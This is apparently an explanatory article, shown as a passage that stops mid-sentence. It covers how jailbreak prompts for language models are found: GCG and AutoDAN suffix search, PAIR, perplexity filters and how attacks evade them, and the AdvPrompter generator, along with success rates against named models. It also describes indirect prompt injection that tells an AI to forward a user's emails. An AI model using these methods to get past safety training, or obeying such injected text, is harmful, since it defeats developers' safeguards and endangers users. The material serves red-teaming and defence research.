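# Training language models to write jailbreak prompts quickly, compared with human red-teaming and slower automatic search

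## What jailbreak testing is, and three ways to do it

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Jailbreak testing is the search for such prompts, usually by the company that built the model and before its public release. It is a form of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system so that its makers can find and fix its faults.

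Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of internet writing. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but it also learns to reproduce toxic and dangerous material. Safety training comes later, when developers train the model again on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes this later training as a curb on harmful outputs that attackers can try to undo. The trained model refuses requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training data, but it may not refuse the same requests in unfamiliar wording.

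Developers attack their own models because of that gap. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to bring in outside testers: to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, add expert knowledge and get an independent view. Jailbreak testing is mostly a way to stress-test safeguards. In one of the paper's cases, testers of the image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", roughly words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before releasing the system.

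The term "red-teaming" can mislead people from computer security, where a red team breaks into networks. At the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, the Georgetown research centre CSET (2024) found that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing by prompts. Attacking the software around a model is a separate job, and a model that withstands every prompt may still run on a badly secured server.

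### A harmless example

Real jailbreak tests ask for harmful material, so this example uses a harmless request instead. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal how a film ends. A user asks how *The Glass Harbour*, an invented film, ends, and the chatbot refuses. A tester then asks the same question but adds "for the plot summary in our film club's archive", and the chatbot describes the last scene. The added words are an adversarial suffix, which is text added after a request to turn a refusal into an answer.

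Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They trained three small chat models never to write the word "purple", using questions that would normally lead the models to write it. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. A computer then searched for suffixes to add to the questions, and with these the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A vague rule cannot explain the failure, because a reply either contains the word or does not. The film rule is harder to judge, since it is unclear whether a chatbot has revealed the ending if it mentions that the heroine is alive in the sequel.

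In both examples the attacker is the user, but in prompt injection, a related kind of attack, it is often someone else. Suppose the film chatbot can read web pages, and a user asks it to summarize a review. The reviewer has hidden an instruction in the page for any AI system reading it to forward the user's emails. The hostile text arrives in a document, and the user is the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) makes the same distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection, and notes that people often confuse the two.

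Users can also carry out prompt injections, so who sends the text doesn't always distinguish them from jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, therefore define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's own safety training to get content the model learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by how it works. The attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted input. Suppose a cinema wrote "no spoilers" into its chatbot's standing instructions, but the model had not been trained to refuse spoilers. A user who overrode that instruction would have carried out a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. Some attacks are both, but neither category contains the other. A model can become much harder to inject without becoming much harder to jailbreak,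 so evidence about one kind of attack may not apply to the other.

### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token number $n+1$ given the first $n$. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is the product of the steps:

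$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A suffix can work because the probabilities of a chatbot's possible replies depend on all the text it is given. Suppose that after the question about *The Glass Harbour* alone, the chatbot gives a probability of 0.97 to openings such as "I can't" and 0.01 to "Sure". Adding a suffix changes these probabilities, and some suffix may reverse them. Every later token also depends on the earlier ones, so a reply that has begun "Sure, the film ends with" seldom turns into a refusal.

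The same probabilities give a measure of how natural a suffix looks. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. For a suffix $q$ of $|q|$ tokens that follows a request $x$, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, compute it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t=1}^{|q|} \log p(q_t \mid x, q_{<t})\right)$$

where $q_{<t}$ stands for the suffix tokens before position $t$ and the logarithm is the natural one. In words: take the log-probability of each token, average, change the sign, and undo the logarithm. If a four-token suffix has log-probabilities of −1.20, −3.90, −0.80 and −4.02, they sum to −9.92 and average −2.48, and $e^{2.48}$ is about 12. The scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step. Paulus and colleagues report that very figure, 12.0, for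 the suffixes their system wrote against a small open model called Vicuna-7b.

At the other end of the scale, a scoring model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that gave each token an equal probability of 1/32,000 would assign any text a perplexity of 32,000. Strings of random tokens usually have even higher perplexity under a real model, because it gives most of the probability to tokens that would make sensible text. A developer can use this difference between random strings and ordinary text to block prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold. Perplexity depends on the scoring model, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they used the same one.

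### Access, transfer and success

How an attacker can search depends on how much of the target model, the model under test, the attacker can see.

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. From these a computer can calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the probability of a given reply.
- Grey-box access gives the output probabilities but no weights or gradients. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more loosely, for anything between full knowledge and almost none.
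- Black-box access gives only text: a prompt goes in and a reply comes out.

A developer testing its own model always has white-box access. Limits on access apply to outsiders, and to developers who want to know what outsiders could do.

These constraints are weaker than one might expect, because an attacker can use a prompt found against one model on another, which is called transfer. The attacker can search on a freely downloadable model, with full access to its weights, and then send the result to a commercial chatbot. Zou and colleagues showed that this works against several commercial systems of 2023, though success varied widely among them.

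The usual score is the attack success rate. In its plain form it is the share of test prompts that draw out the unwanted behaviour. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the target's reply to the $i$-th of $N$ prompts, $y$ is the behaviour the tester is after, and $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Attackers can try more than once, however, so Paulus and colleagues report ASR@k: the share of requests for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The choice of $k$ makes a large difference. If every attempt to extract a film ending had an independent 20% chance, ASR@1 would be 20% and ASR@10 would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since some endings are better guarded than others, and the rise is normally smaller. Even so, a comparison of one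 method's ASR@10 with another's ASR@1 says little about which writes the better prompt.

The function $c$ is the judge, the rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. The simplest judge checks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every reply without one as a success. It would count "I'm sorry, I can't reveal that the harbourmaster did it" as a failed attack, even though the reply gives away the ending, and "Sure! You'll have to watch it" as a successful one, even though it reveals nothing. A second language model can instead read the request and the reply together and score them, but this takes more compute and brings errors of its own.

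### The standard request sets

Testers also need an agreed list of things to ask for, and two lists dominate the research. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, on themes such as misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. An attack on a string succeeds only if the target model produces it exactly, while any reasonable attempt to comply with an instruction counts as a success. Later work mostly uses the instructions. Paulus and colleagues count 520 of them and set aside a fifth for the final test.

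HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, contains 510 behaviours. The authors drew up the list by hand after condensing the usage policies of four AI companies. They sort the behaviours by subject into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. A separate sorting goes by form:

| Form of request | Number | What the target model receives |
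|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A self-contained instruction, much as in AdvBench |
| Copyright | 100 | An instruction to produce copyrighted text |
| Contextual | 100 | An instruction with a passage of background it refers to |
| Multimodal | 110 | An instruction with an image |

The contextual requests are the more informative addition, because many AdvBench-style questions can be answered with a search engine, whereas a request tied to a specific passage asks for work that a search engine would not do. HarmBench also reserves 410 behaviours for testing, which nobody is supposed to use to tune an attack or a defence, and supplies its own judges. The copyright judge checks for matching text. The judge for the other behaviours is a language model that HarmBench's makers trained to approximate human verdicts, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance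 and Security* (2026) reports that it agrees with those verdicts about as well as GPT-4 does.

### People, search and trained generators

The oldest way to find a jailbreak is to have people write prompts, read the replies and try again. Ahmad and colleagues value human testers most where a model can do something new and no reliable benchmark exists yet, and where only a specialist, such as a lawyer or biologist, could recognize a dangerous answer. CSET adds that software cannot decide what should count as a flaw. The usual complaint is that manual testing does not scale, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that it cannot cover the range of situations a widely used model will encounter.

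Per-prompt search uses an algorithm to run a new optimization for every request. The algorithm changes the prompt slightly, measures whether the desired reply has become more probable, keeps the change if so, and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. The best-known example is GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced along with AdvBench. Researchers testing whether a defence works tend to favour search, as Kim and colleagues did with "purple", because it optimizes directly against the model being tested and doesn't need a person to think of attacks. To avoid a separate search for each request, the algorithm can instead look for a universal suffix, one fixed string that works on many requests.

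The third option is to train a generator, a second language model that writes adversarial prompts against the target. This is a form of amortization, because the developer trains one model to predict solutions instead of solving each problem from scratch. The central example is AdvPrompter, by Paulus and colleagues, which can write a suffix in a second or two once trained. Generators are most attractive to people who need many attacks, especially for training a safer model. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) argues for them by criticizing the other two methods, saying that experts are slow and that automatic tests using a fixed set of attacks lack creativity. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), in a short history of the field, places language models that write test prompts before the wave of search algorithms.

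Few developers use only one method. OpenAI has used manual, automated and mixed testing, sometimes having people write a first batch of prompts and a model generate thousands of variations. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked well against all of them and no defence stopped every attack.

Supporters of trained generators often call them "adaptive", a word that covers several different abilities. Paulus and colleagues mean that the generator fits the suffix to the request. Their generator would write different suffixes for a question about a heist film and a question about a romance, even if those films were absent from its training, whereas a universal suffix would be the same for both. A generator that is adaptive in this sense does not necessarily use the target's replies.

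Other attackers react to replies. If the model refuses to give the ending, such an attacker might ask about the opening scene and work forward from there. Vassilev and colleagues use "multi-turn adaptive attack" in this sense, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a trained attacker aimed mainly at prompt injection, also sends a prompt, observes the response and revises. The attacker's weights can stay fixed throughout, since the earlier replies are part of the text it reads. The weights change only if training continues during the attack, so that whatever worked on the first fifty films alters the generator that writes the prompt for the fifty-first. Papers on defences also use "adaptive" in another sense. Kim and colleagues' adaptive suffixes are ones they optimized afresh against a model that had already learned to resist the old ones.

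## The case for searching afresh for each prompt, and why the results were often gibberish

Per-prompt search looks for a suffix that makes a desired reply more probable, so the attacker has to specify that reply in advance. Someone who wants to know how *The Glass Harbour* ends can't do this, because they don't know the ending, and a correct answer could be worded in many ways anyway.

Zou and colleagues got round this by aiming only at the start of the reply. Their method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), searches for a suffix that makes the chatbot likely to begin "Sure, here is how *The Glass Harbour* ends". A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer. The target includes the film's name because a suffix telling the chatbot to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

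If $x$ is the request, $q$ the suffix and $y$ the affirmative opening, the search tries to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\log p(y \mid x, q)$$

If a suffix raises the chatbot's probability of producing the whole opening from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.69.

### How GCG finds a suffix

Nobody can try every suffix, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, suffixes of 20 tokens. There are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 options even for changing one token in an existing suffix, and the attacker would have to run the model on each to learn its loss.

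GCG uses gradients to shorten the list of possible swaps. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, but a token can't change slightly into another. GCG therefore writes each token as a row of 32,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient can then be used to estimate how the loss would change if a little weight moved from the current token to any other. One calculation gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position.

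The estimates are rough because a real swap replaces the whole token, so GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlist, runs the target model on each to get the true loss, makes the best swap and repeats the process. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put the number of model runs in a typical search at 513,000, divided between two models. That is about 256,000 runs each, fewer than it would take to check every single-token swap once. The search still needs five or six orders of magnitude more runs than an attack on an image classifier, because an attacker can change pixels, unlike tokens, by small amounts.

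An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used gradients in the same way but chose one position in advance each round and considered swaps only there, whereas GCG considers swaps at every position. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open model Vicuna reproduce harmful strings exactly, this seemingly minor change raised the success rate from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG.

### The case for a separate search

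A developer who wants to know whether any short piece of text can make a model answer a particular request can test this directly by searching for such text. This is a demanding test of the model, and the result doesn't depend on the request resembling the examples that a generator learned from.

In 2024, Paulus and colleagues compared GCG suffixes found separately for each request with a single universal GCG suffix. The separate suffixes succeeded on 99.1% of the training requests for Vicuna-7b, a model with weak defences, and 23.7% for Llama-2-7b-chat. The universal suffix succeeded on 55.2% and 0.3% of the same requests, respectively. Fitting the suffix to the request helped greatly, especially against the better-defended model. These figures are dated, since both models are from 2023. The researchers also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

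A successful search gives the developer a suffix to study and a reply to check, but a failed one is weaker evidence because a better algorithm might have succeeded.

### Why the suffixes are gibberish

GCG's loss measures only how probable the affirmative opening is. It includes no penalty for unreadable text, and nearly all of the $10^{90}$ possible suffixes are unreadable, so a readable result would be a coincidence.

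Researchers who want readable suffixes add a second term to the loss. Paulus and colleagues write the total as

$$\mathcal{L}(x, q, y) = \ell_\phi(y \mid x, q) + \lambda\, \ell_\eta(q \mid x)$$

The first term is the target loss, which is low when the target model is likely to produce the opening. Paulus and colleagues also give extra weight to the first few tokens of the opening. The second term measures how unlikely the suffix is as ordinary text, by adding up the negative log-probabilities that a separate language model assigns to the suffix's tokens. The fluency weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts.

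Suppose a search for the ending of *The Glass Harbour* has come down to two suffixes, with these invented scores:

| Suffix | Target loss | Unlikeliness | Total with $\lambda = 0$ | Total with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2.0 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Nonsense | 1.2 | 55 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The nonsense suffix is the better attack, because it gives the opening a probability of about 30%, compared with 14% for the fluent suffix. With a fluency weight of 0, as in GCG, the search picks the nonsense suffix. It switches to the fluent one at a weight of about 0.018, and so picks the fluent one at 0.1. With a very large weight, the search would pick fluent sentences that have no effect on the chatbot.

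The difference in unlikeliness between the two suffixes is realistic. If both had five tokens, their perplexities would be about 7 and 60,000. For universal suffixes against Vicuna-7b, Paulus and colleagues measured perplexities of about 91,000 for GCG and 76 for AutoDAN, a search method by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) that includes a fluency term. Searching separately for each prompt gave similar results, about 92,000 for GCG and 83 for AutoDAN, both well above AdvPrompter's 12.

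The scoring model, Llama 2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000. Its perplexity on GCG's tokens was 91,000, which is worse than uniform guessing, as is usual for random tokens.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find garbled prompts that made a model continue in the same way as an ordinary sentence did. They then removed one token at a time to see which ones mattered. Most of the effect usually came from a single token, often a punctuation mark at the end, and many of the others had little effect. Ordinary prompts showed a similar pattern, but the garbled ones used words that were rare in the model's training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models learn less about rare tokens, which may therefore give the search a stronger signal to follow.

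### Why models respond to nonsense

Nonsense can steer language models precisely, which is odd because they learn from ordinary text. In a harmless example from *Unnatural language processing* (2023), a model had to name the continent a place belongs to, and a garbled, computer-generated prompt worked better than a sensible sentence written by a person. The model processed the two kinds of prompt differently at every stage, but the experiments did not show why the garbled one worked better.

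Part of the explanation is that text can look meaningless and still carry information. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search like GCG's to scramble short passages about invented things into text that two models could still translate back. Five other models then answered questions about the passages. They got 80% right from the scrambled versions, 98% from the originals, and 54% from versions in which the words were merely shuffled and symbols inserted. On simple arithmetic problems, the scores were 54% for scrambled text, 88% for the originals and 27% for shuffled text. The researchers conclude that models can ignore the irrelevant tokens and work out the meaning from the rest.

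A jailbreak suffix may not need to mean anything, though, as long as it prevents a refusal. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Google model, Gemma2-2B, and tried them with 741 harmful instructions. To find out how the successful ones worked, they blocked information from passing from the suffix to different parts of the text. A chat program adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins, and the model chooses its first word at the last of these. Nearly every attack failed when the researchers blocked information from the suffix to these tokens, but blocking it to other parts of the text made much less difference.

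Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed at this point. In some layers, the suffix supplied almost all the information. The request therefore had little influence where a refusal would normally begin, though the model could still use it later when writing the answer. GCG suffixes dominated about one and a half times as strongly as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the suffixes that worked on the most requests dominated most. Damping this effect at least halved the attack's success rate and did little harm to the model's ordinary answers.

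An affirmative opening is also a sensible target because of where safety training seems to act. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) links several kinds of attack to safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack that needs no search, because the attacker writes the affirmative opening directly into the model's reply. In four models, this reduced refusals to chance level. But a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect that the requests were harmful as clearly as when the models refused. The experiments don't establish whether the opening actively suppresses refusal or simply makes it an unlikely way to continue.

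### Perplexity filters and their false alarms

Developers can use a perplexity filter to catch gibberish. Jain and colleagues tested one that blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity than all the plain requests in AdvBench. It caught every GCG prompt for four open models and about 99% of those for a fifth. A second version measured perplexity in stretches of ten tokens, to detect short bursts of nonsense in long, ordinary prompts, and caught all the GCG prompts.

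The filters also blocked harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the first version blocked about 6% on average and the second about 9%. The rate ranged from under 3% to 16%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to reject around one in ten ordinary queries, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

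An attacker who knows about the filter can add a fluency term to the search. Jain and colleagues tried this with GCG and found that it could not optimize for both fluency and jailbreaking. As they raised the fluency weight, the attack soon did no better than the request alone. At a weight of 0.1, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and 20-token suffixes 32%, but most of the 10-token suffixes still failed to pass the 10-token filter. The researchers left open whether filters were stronger for text than for images, or whether the search algorithms of 2023 were just weak.

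### Searching for readable text

AutoDAN appeared a month later and showed that the algorithm had been much of the problem. GCG starts with a complete string and edits it anywhere, and a change to an early word can ruin the sense of everything after it. AutoDAN writes its suffix from left to right, as a language model does. It gives each possible next token $t$ the score

$$w \log p(y \mid x, q, t) + \log p(t \mid x, q)$$

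where $q$ is the suffix so far. The first part measures how much the token helps the attack and the second how naturally it follows, while $w$ sets the balance between them.

This balance depends on the sentence. Dozens of words would read naturally after "for the plot summary in our", so the choice among them depends on the attack term. After "for the film club's arch", the fluency term outweighs the attack term because almost nothing but "ive" fits. AutoDAN also uses fluency to draw up the shortlist. Zhu and colleagues found that a shortlist based on the attack's gradients alone contained almost no readable tokens, so it was too late to consider fluency when choosing from it.

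The tests used Vicuna-7B and a perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 10% of 20,000 real user prompts. Universal GCG suffixes succeeded on 96% of new requests without the filter and on none with it. The filter cut the success rate of a GCG version with a fluency penalty from 87% to 21%, but AutoDAN's stayed at 88%. AutoDAN's suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for real user prompts, so by this measure they looked more like ordinary text than most real prompts did. (Paulus and colleagues' perplexity figure of 76 for AutoDAN comes from a different scoring model.) To push AutoDAN's success below 60%, the filter would have had to flag over 90% of normal prompts.

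Readable suffixes also transferred better to other models. Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and then tested them on the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AutoDAN's suffixes got past GPT-3.5's safety training 66% of the time and GPT-4's 29% of the time, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG's. Many of AutoDAN's suffixes used tricks familiar from human jailbreaks, such as setting the request in a fictional world or demanding an unusual format, although the researchers had given the algorithm no examples. Readable suffixes may transfer better because different models learn to respond to the same ordinary sentences, whereas a nonsense string may exploit a quirk of a single model.

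Readable suffixes were harder to find against a stronger target. When Paulus and colleagues ran a separate AutoDAN search for each request to Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack succeeded 20.9% of the time, nearly as often as GCG, but the perplexity of its suffixes rose to 429.

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a different method to produce readable prompts. It has a chat model rewrite the request, sends the new version to the target, and has the chat model revise it based on the reply. It needs no gradients, so it works with black-box access. Like a trained generator, PAIR uses a language model to write attacks, but it is still per-prompt search because the chat model's weights never change and each new request starts from scratch.

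### Comparing attacks under the same limits

The inventors of these attacks tested them under different conditions, so the success rates are hard to compare. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) set common rules in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, requiring prompts to meet a fluency threshold and capping the computing each attack could use.

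Boreiko and colleagues measured fluency with a bigram model, which counts how often one token follows another. The probability of "harbour" after "glass" is the number of times "glass harbour" occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times "glass" occurs. They took their counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other writing. The score doesn't depend on which model is being attacked, and anyone can see which pair of tokens made a prompt look suspicious. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, and applied it to every stretch of eight tokens.

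They then adapted each attack to the filter, mostly by having it discard any candidate that would not pass. These are the average success rates on ten open models, for 300 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | How it finds a prompt | Original version, no filter | Adapted version, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token swaps inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Token swaps guided by gradients | 28% | 24% |
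| PAIR | A chat model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Extends several partial suffixes and keeps the best | 10% | 10% |

The study also included a method called AutoDan, which is different from Zhu and colleagues' method of the same name. It averaged 19% after adaptation.

The two attacks that swap tokens lost little effectiveness when they had to pass the filter, and still beat PAIR, whose prompts are fluent by design. This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that GCG could not cope with a fluency requirement. Differences in how strict the filters were probably explain much of the gap. Boreiko and colleagues' main filter blocked about one ordinary text in a thousand, while Jain and colleagues' blocked more than one in twenty. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened theirs to block one in twenty, even PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate against Llama-2-7b. A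 stricter filter therefore weakens the search, but it also blocks many more harmless prompts.

A bigram filter also looks only at neighbouring tokens, so a string of common pairs can pass without making sense as a whole. PRS succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-2-7b whether the filter used bigrams or a full language model, though the attack needed about four and a half times as much computation with the language-model filter.

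False alarms also varied by language. Boreiko and colleagues translated their requests into other languages and found that the filter, built mostly from English text, rejected 69% of them in Finnish, 38% in French and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese. A company that used this filter unchanged would reject many harmless requests from its European users.

The comparison is imperfect because each attack kept its own rule for when to stop. Some used less computing than they were allowed, and PAIR might have done better with more attempts. Even so, the results show that a failed search is weak evidence that a model is safe. Against Llama-3-8b, the original version of GCG succeeded on 9% of requests and PRS on 95%, so a developer who had tested that model only with GCG would have thought it fairly safe. The same caution applies to GCG's 23.7% against Llama-2-7b-chat,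 since PRS reached 82% on that model in Boreiko and colleagues' tests.

### Better targets for the search

Some of GCG's failures come from its target, the affirmative opening, rather than from its search. For *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and read the replies themselves. About nine in ten attacks failed on each model. As the search lowered the loss, the models refused less often but gave more replies that were incomplete or beside the point. The film chatbot might say "Sure, here is how *The Glass Harbour* ends" and then stop, or make up a silly ending. Even when the team wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero, most answers still failed. This happened more often with newer models, so the assumption that a model will answer once it has said "Sure" had become less reliable.

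The target was also too rigid. Llama-3 tends to begin its answers with "Here", so a search for "Sure, here is" spends effort on changing the model's style. The AdvPrefix method starts by collecting possible openings from models without safety training. It keeps those that the target model is already fairly likely to use and that tend to lead to a full answer. The search then looks for a prompt that makes any of them likely:

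$$\min_q \; -\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x, q)$$

where $Y$ is the set of chosen openings. If a suffix gives two openings probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is 0.69. With only the first opening as a target it would be 1.6, even though the chatbot would behave in exactly the same way. The new target raised GCG's success on Llama-3 from 16% to 70% by the team's own strict standard, and to 80% when the search could write the whole prompt instead of a suffix.

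In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar faults in the target and corrected them differently. Their prompt tells the model how to begin its reply, so the search doesn't have to force that opening. They also score only the first few tokens of the reply, because writing "Step 1" in bold shouldn't count as a failure. They searched for universal prompts using 20 requests and tested them on 200. Success on Llama-3-8B rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, and results varied far less between runs. On seven other models not used in the search, average success rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Most of this gain came from stating the opening. The gain varied by model, and success on GPT-4 rose only from 5.8% to 13.5%.

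These results suggest that earlier studies underestimated what search could do because researchers had given it a poor target. The algorithms have also improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new ones that outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms, mostly by recombining ideas from them.

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) did not specify a target reply, but searched for suffixes that weaken a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. This worked better when they targeted the pattern throughout the model than at a single point. Smaller models remained vulnerable, while larger ones resisted both this attack and ordinary suffix search. Because the team had limited computing power, it is unclear whether the larger models are safer or their weaknesses take longer to find.

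## The case for training a generator: AdvPrompter

Per-prompt search starts from scratch for each prompt. A developer who has found suffixes for a hundred film questions has no advantage on the next one, even if all hundred suffixes work in much the same way. Amos (2025), one of AdvPrompter's inventors, criticizes such methods in *On meta prompt optimization and coding agents* for being slow, solving similar problems repeatedly, and carrying nothing over from one problem to the next.

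A universal suffix reuses what earlier searches found, but it can't adapt to the request. In April 2024 Paulus and colleagues, at Meta and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried to reuse search results while still fitting the suffix to each request. They trained a language model to read a request and predict a good suffix for it. They published the code and hope that companies will use it to test and retrain their chatbots.

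### Paying once to learn the answers

A taxi driver new to a city can use a map to work out the best route for each passenger, which is reliable but slow. Or the driver can spend months learning the streets and then set off at once, even to unfamiliar addresses. The quick route may be a little longer than the best one, and the study is wasted if the driver moves to another city.

Training a generator is a form of amortization, a term from finance for spreading an upfront cost over time. Amos compares search to slow thinking and amortization to fast thinking. He puts the speedup from amortization at 25,000-fold or more for variational autoencoders, which are models that learn to compress data and generate more of it.

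Written as formulas, the different attacks look much alike. Let $\mathcal{L}(x, q, y)$ be the total loss for a request $x$, a suffix $q$ and an affirmative opening $y$, which is the target loss plus the weighted fluency penalty. Per-prompt search takes one request and solves

$$\min_q \; \mathcal{L}(x, q, y)$$

The search for a universal suffix adds up the loss over a whole list $\mathcal{D}$ of requests and their openings:

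$$\min_q \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, q, y)$$

AdvPrompter's objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, q_\theta(x), y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $q_\theta(x)$ for the suffix it writes after reading $x$. The first two formulas look for a string of tokens. The third looks for weights, and a generator with good weights can write a suffix for a request outside the list without any further optimization. It doesn't need to see the opening $y$, because the request already implies it: "Tell me how the film ends" becomes "Sure, here is how the film ends".

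Paulus and colleagues expect new problems to take little compute to solve if they come "from the same distribution" as the training problems. A generator trained to get a chatbot to reveal film endings may be of little use for getting it to reveal the answers to a pub quiz.

### Why ordinary training failed

Developers usually train a model by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and changing the weights in the direction that lowers it. That is hard to do here because a suffix is made of whole tokens, so the loss doesn't change smoothly with the generator's weights. For example, a small change in the weights might raise the generator's probability of writing "film" from 31% to 32%. If "film" was already the top choice, the suffix and the chatbot's reaction stay the same. If the change makes "film" the top choice, the suffix changes abruptly.

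Another difficulty is that each word of the suffix depends on the words before it. Paulus and colleagues compare this to a robot arm with several joints. If every joint adjusts according to where its own segment is pointing, the shoulder's movement also swings the elbow and wrist, which immediately makes their corrections wrong. The task is easy if someone supplies the correct angle for every joint, because each can then move independently.

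For a generator, the equivalent of the correct angles is a finished suffix to imitate. The generator can learn to predict each word from the example's earlier words rather than from its own output. Engineers call this teacher forcing, and it is the usual way to train language models. But it requires good suffixes, and at the start there are none.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples. The generator writes a suffix, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write suffixes that score well. Paulus and colleagues tried this with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard method for training chatbots on human preferences, using 1 minus the target loss as the score. When they trained on a single request to Vicuna-7b, the scores rose and the generator eventually found a suffix that got an answer. But the loss fell only slightly when they used the whole training set, and the attack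 success rate did not improve.

Paulus and colleagues suggest two reasons why PPO worked poorly. The generator chooses from about 32,000 tokens at each step, whereas earlier researchers who optimized prompts in a similar way had cut the vocabulary to between 50 and 200. Successes are also so rare that the generator has very little to learn from. When a company uses PPO to improve a chatbot, the model's answers are mostly good from the start, so training only has to favour the better ones. However, Paulus and colleagues tried only one version of PPO, so their result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

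### Searching and imitating in turn

Their solution was to use a search to find the examples. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a search looks for a suffix that has a lower loss than the generator's own suffix but that the generator would still be fairly likely to write:

$$q(x, y) \approx \arg\min_q \; \mathcal{L}(x, q, y) + \lambda\, \ell_\theta(q \mid x)$$

The last term, $\ell_\theta(q \mid x)$, is the negative log-probability that the generator assigns to the suffix, so it is large for suffixes the generator would hardly ever write. In the second step, the program fine-tunes the generator to make the suffixes from the search more likely:

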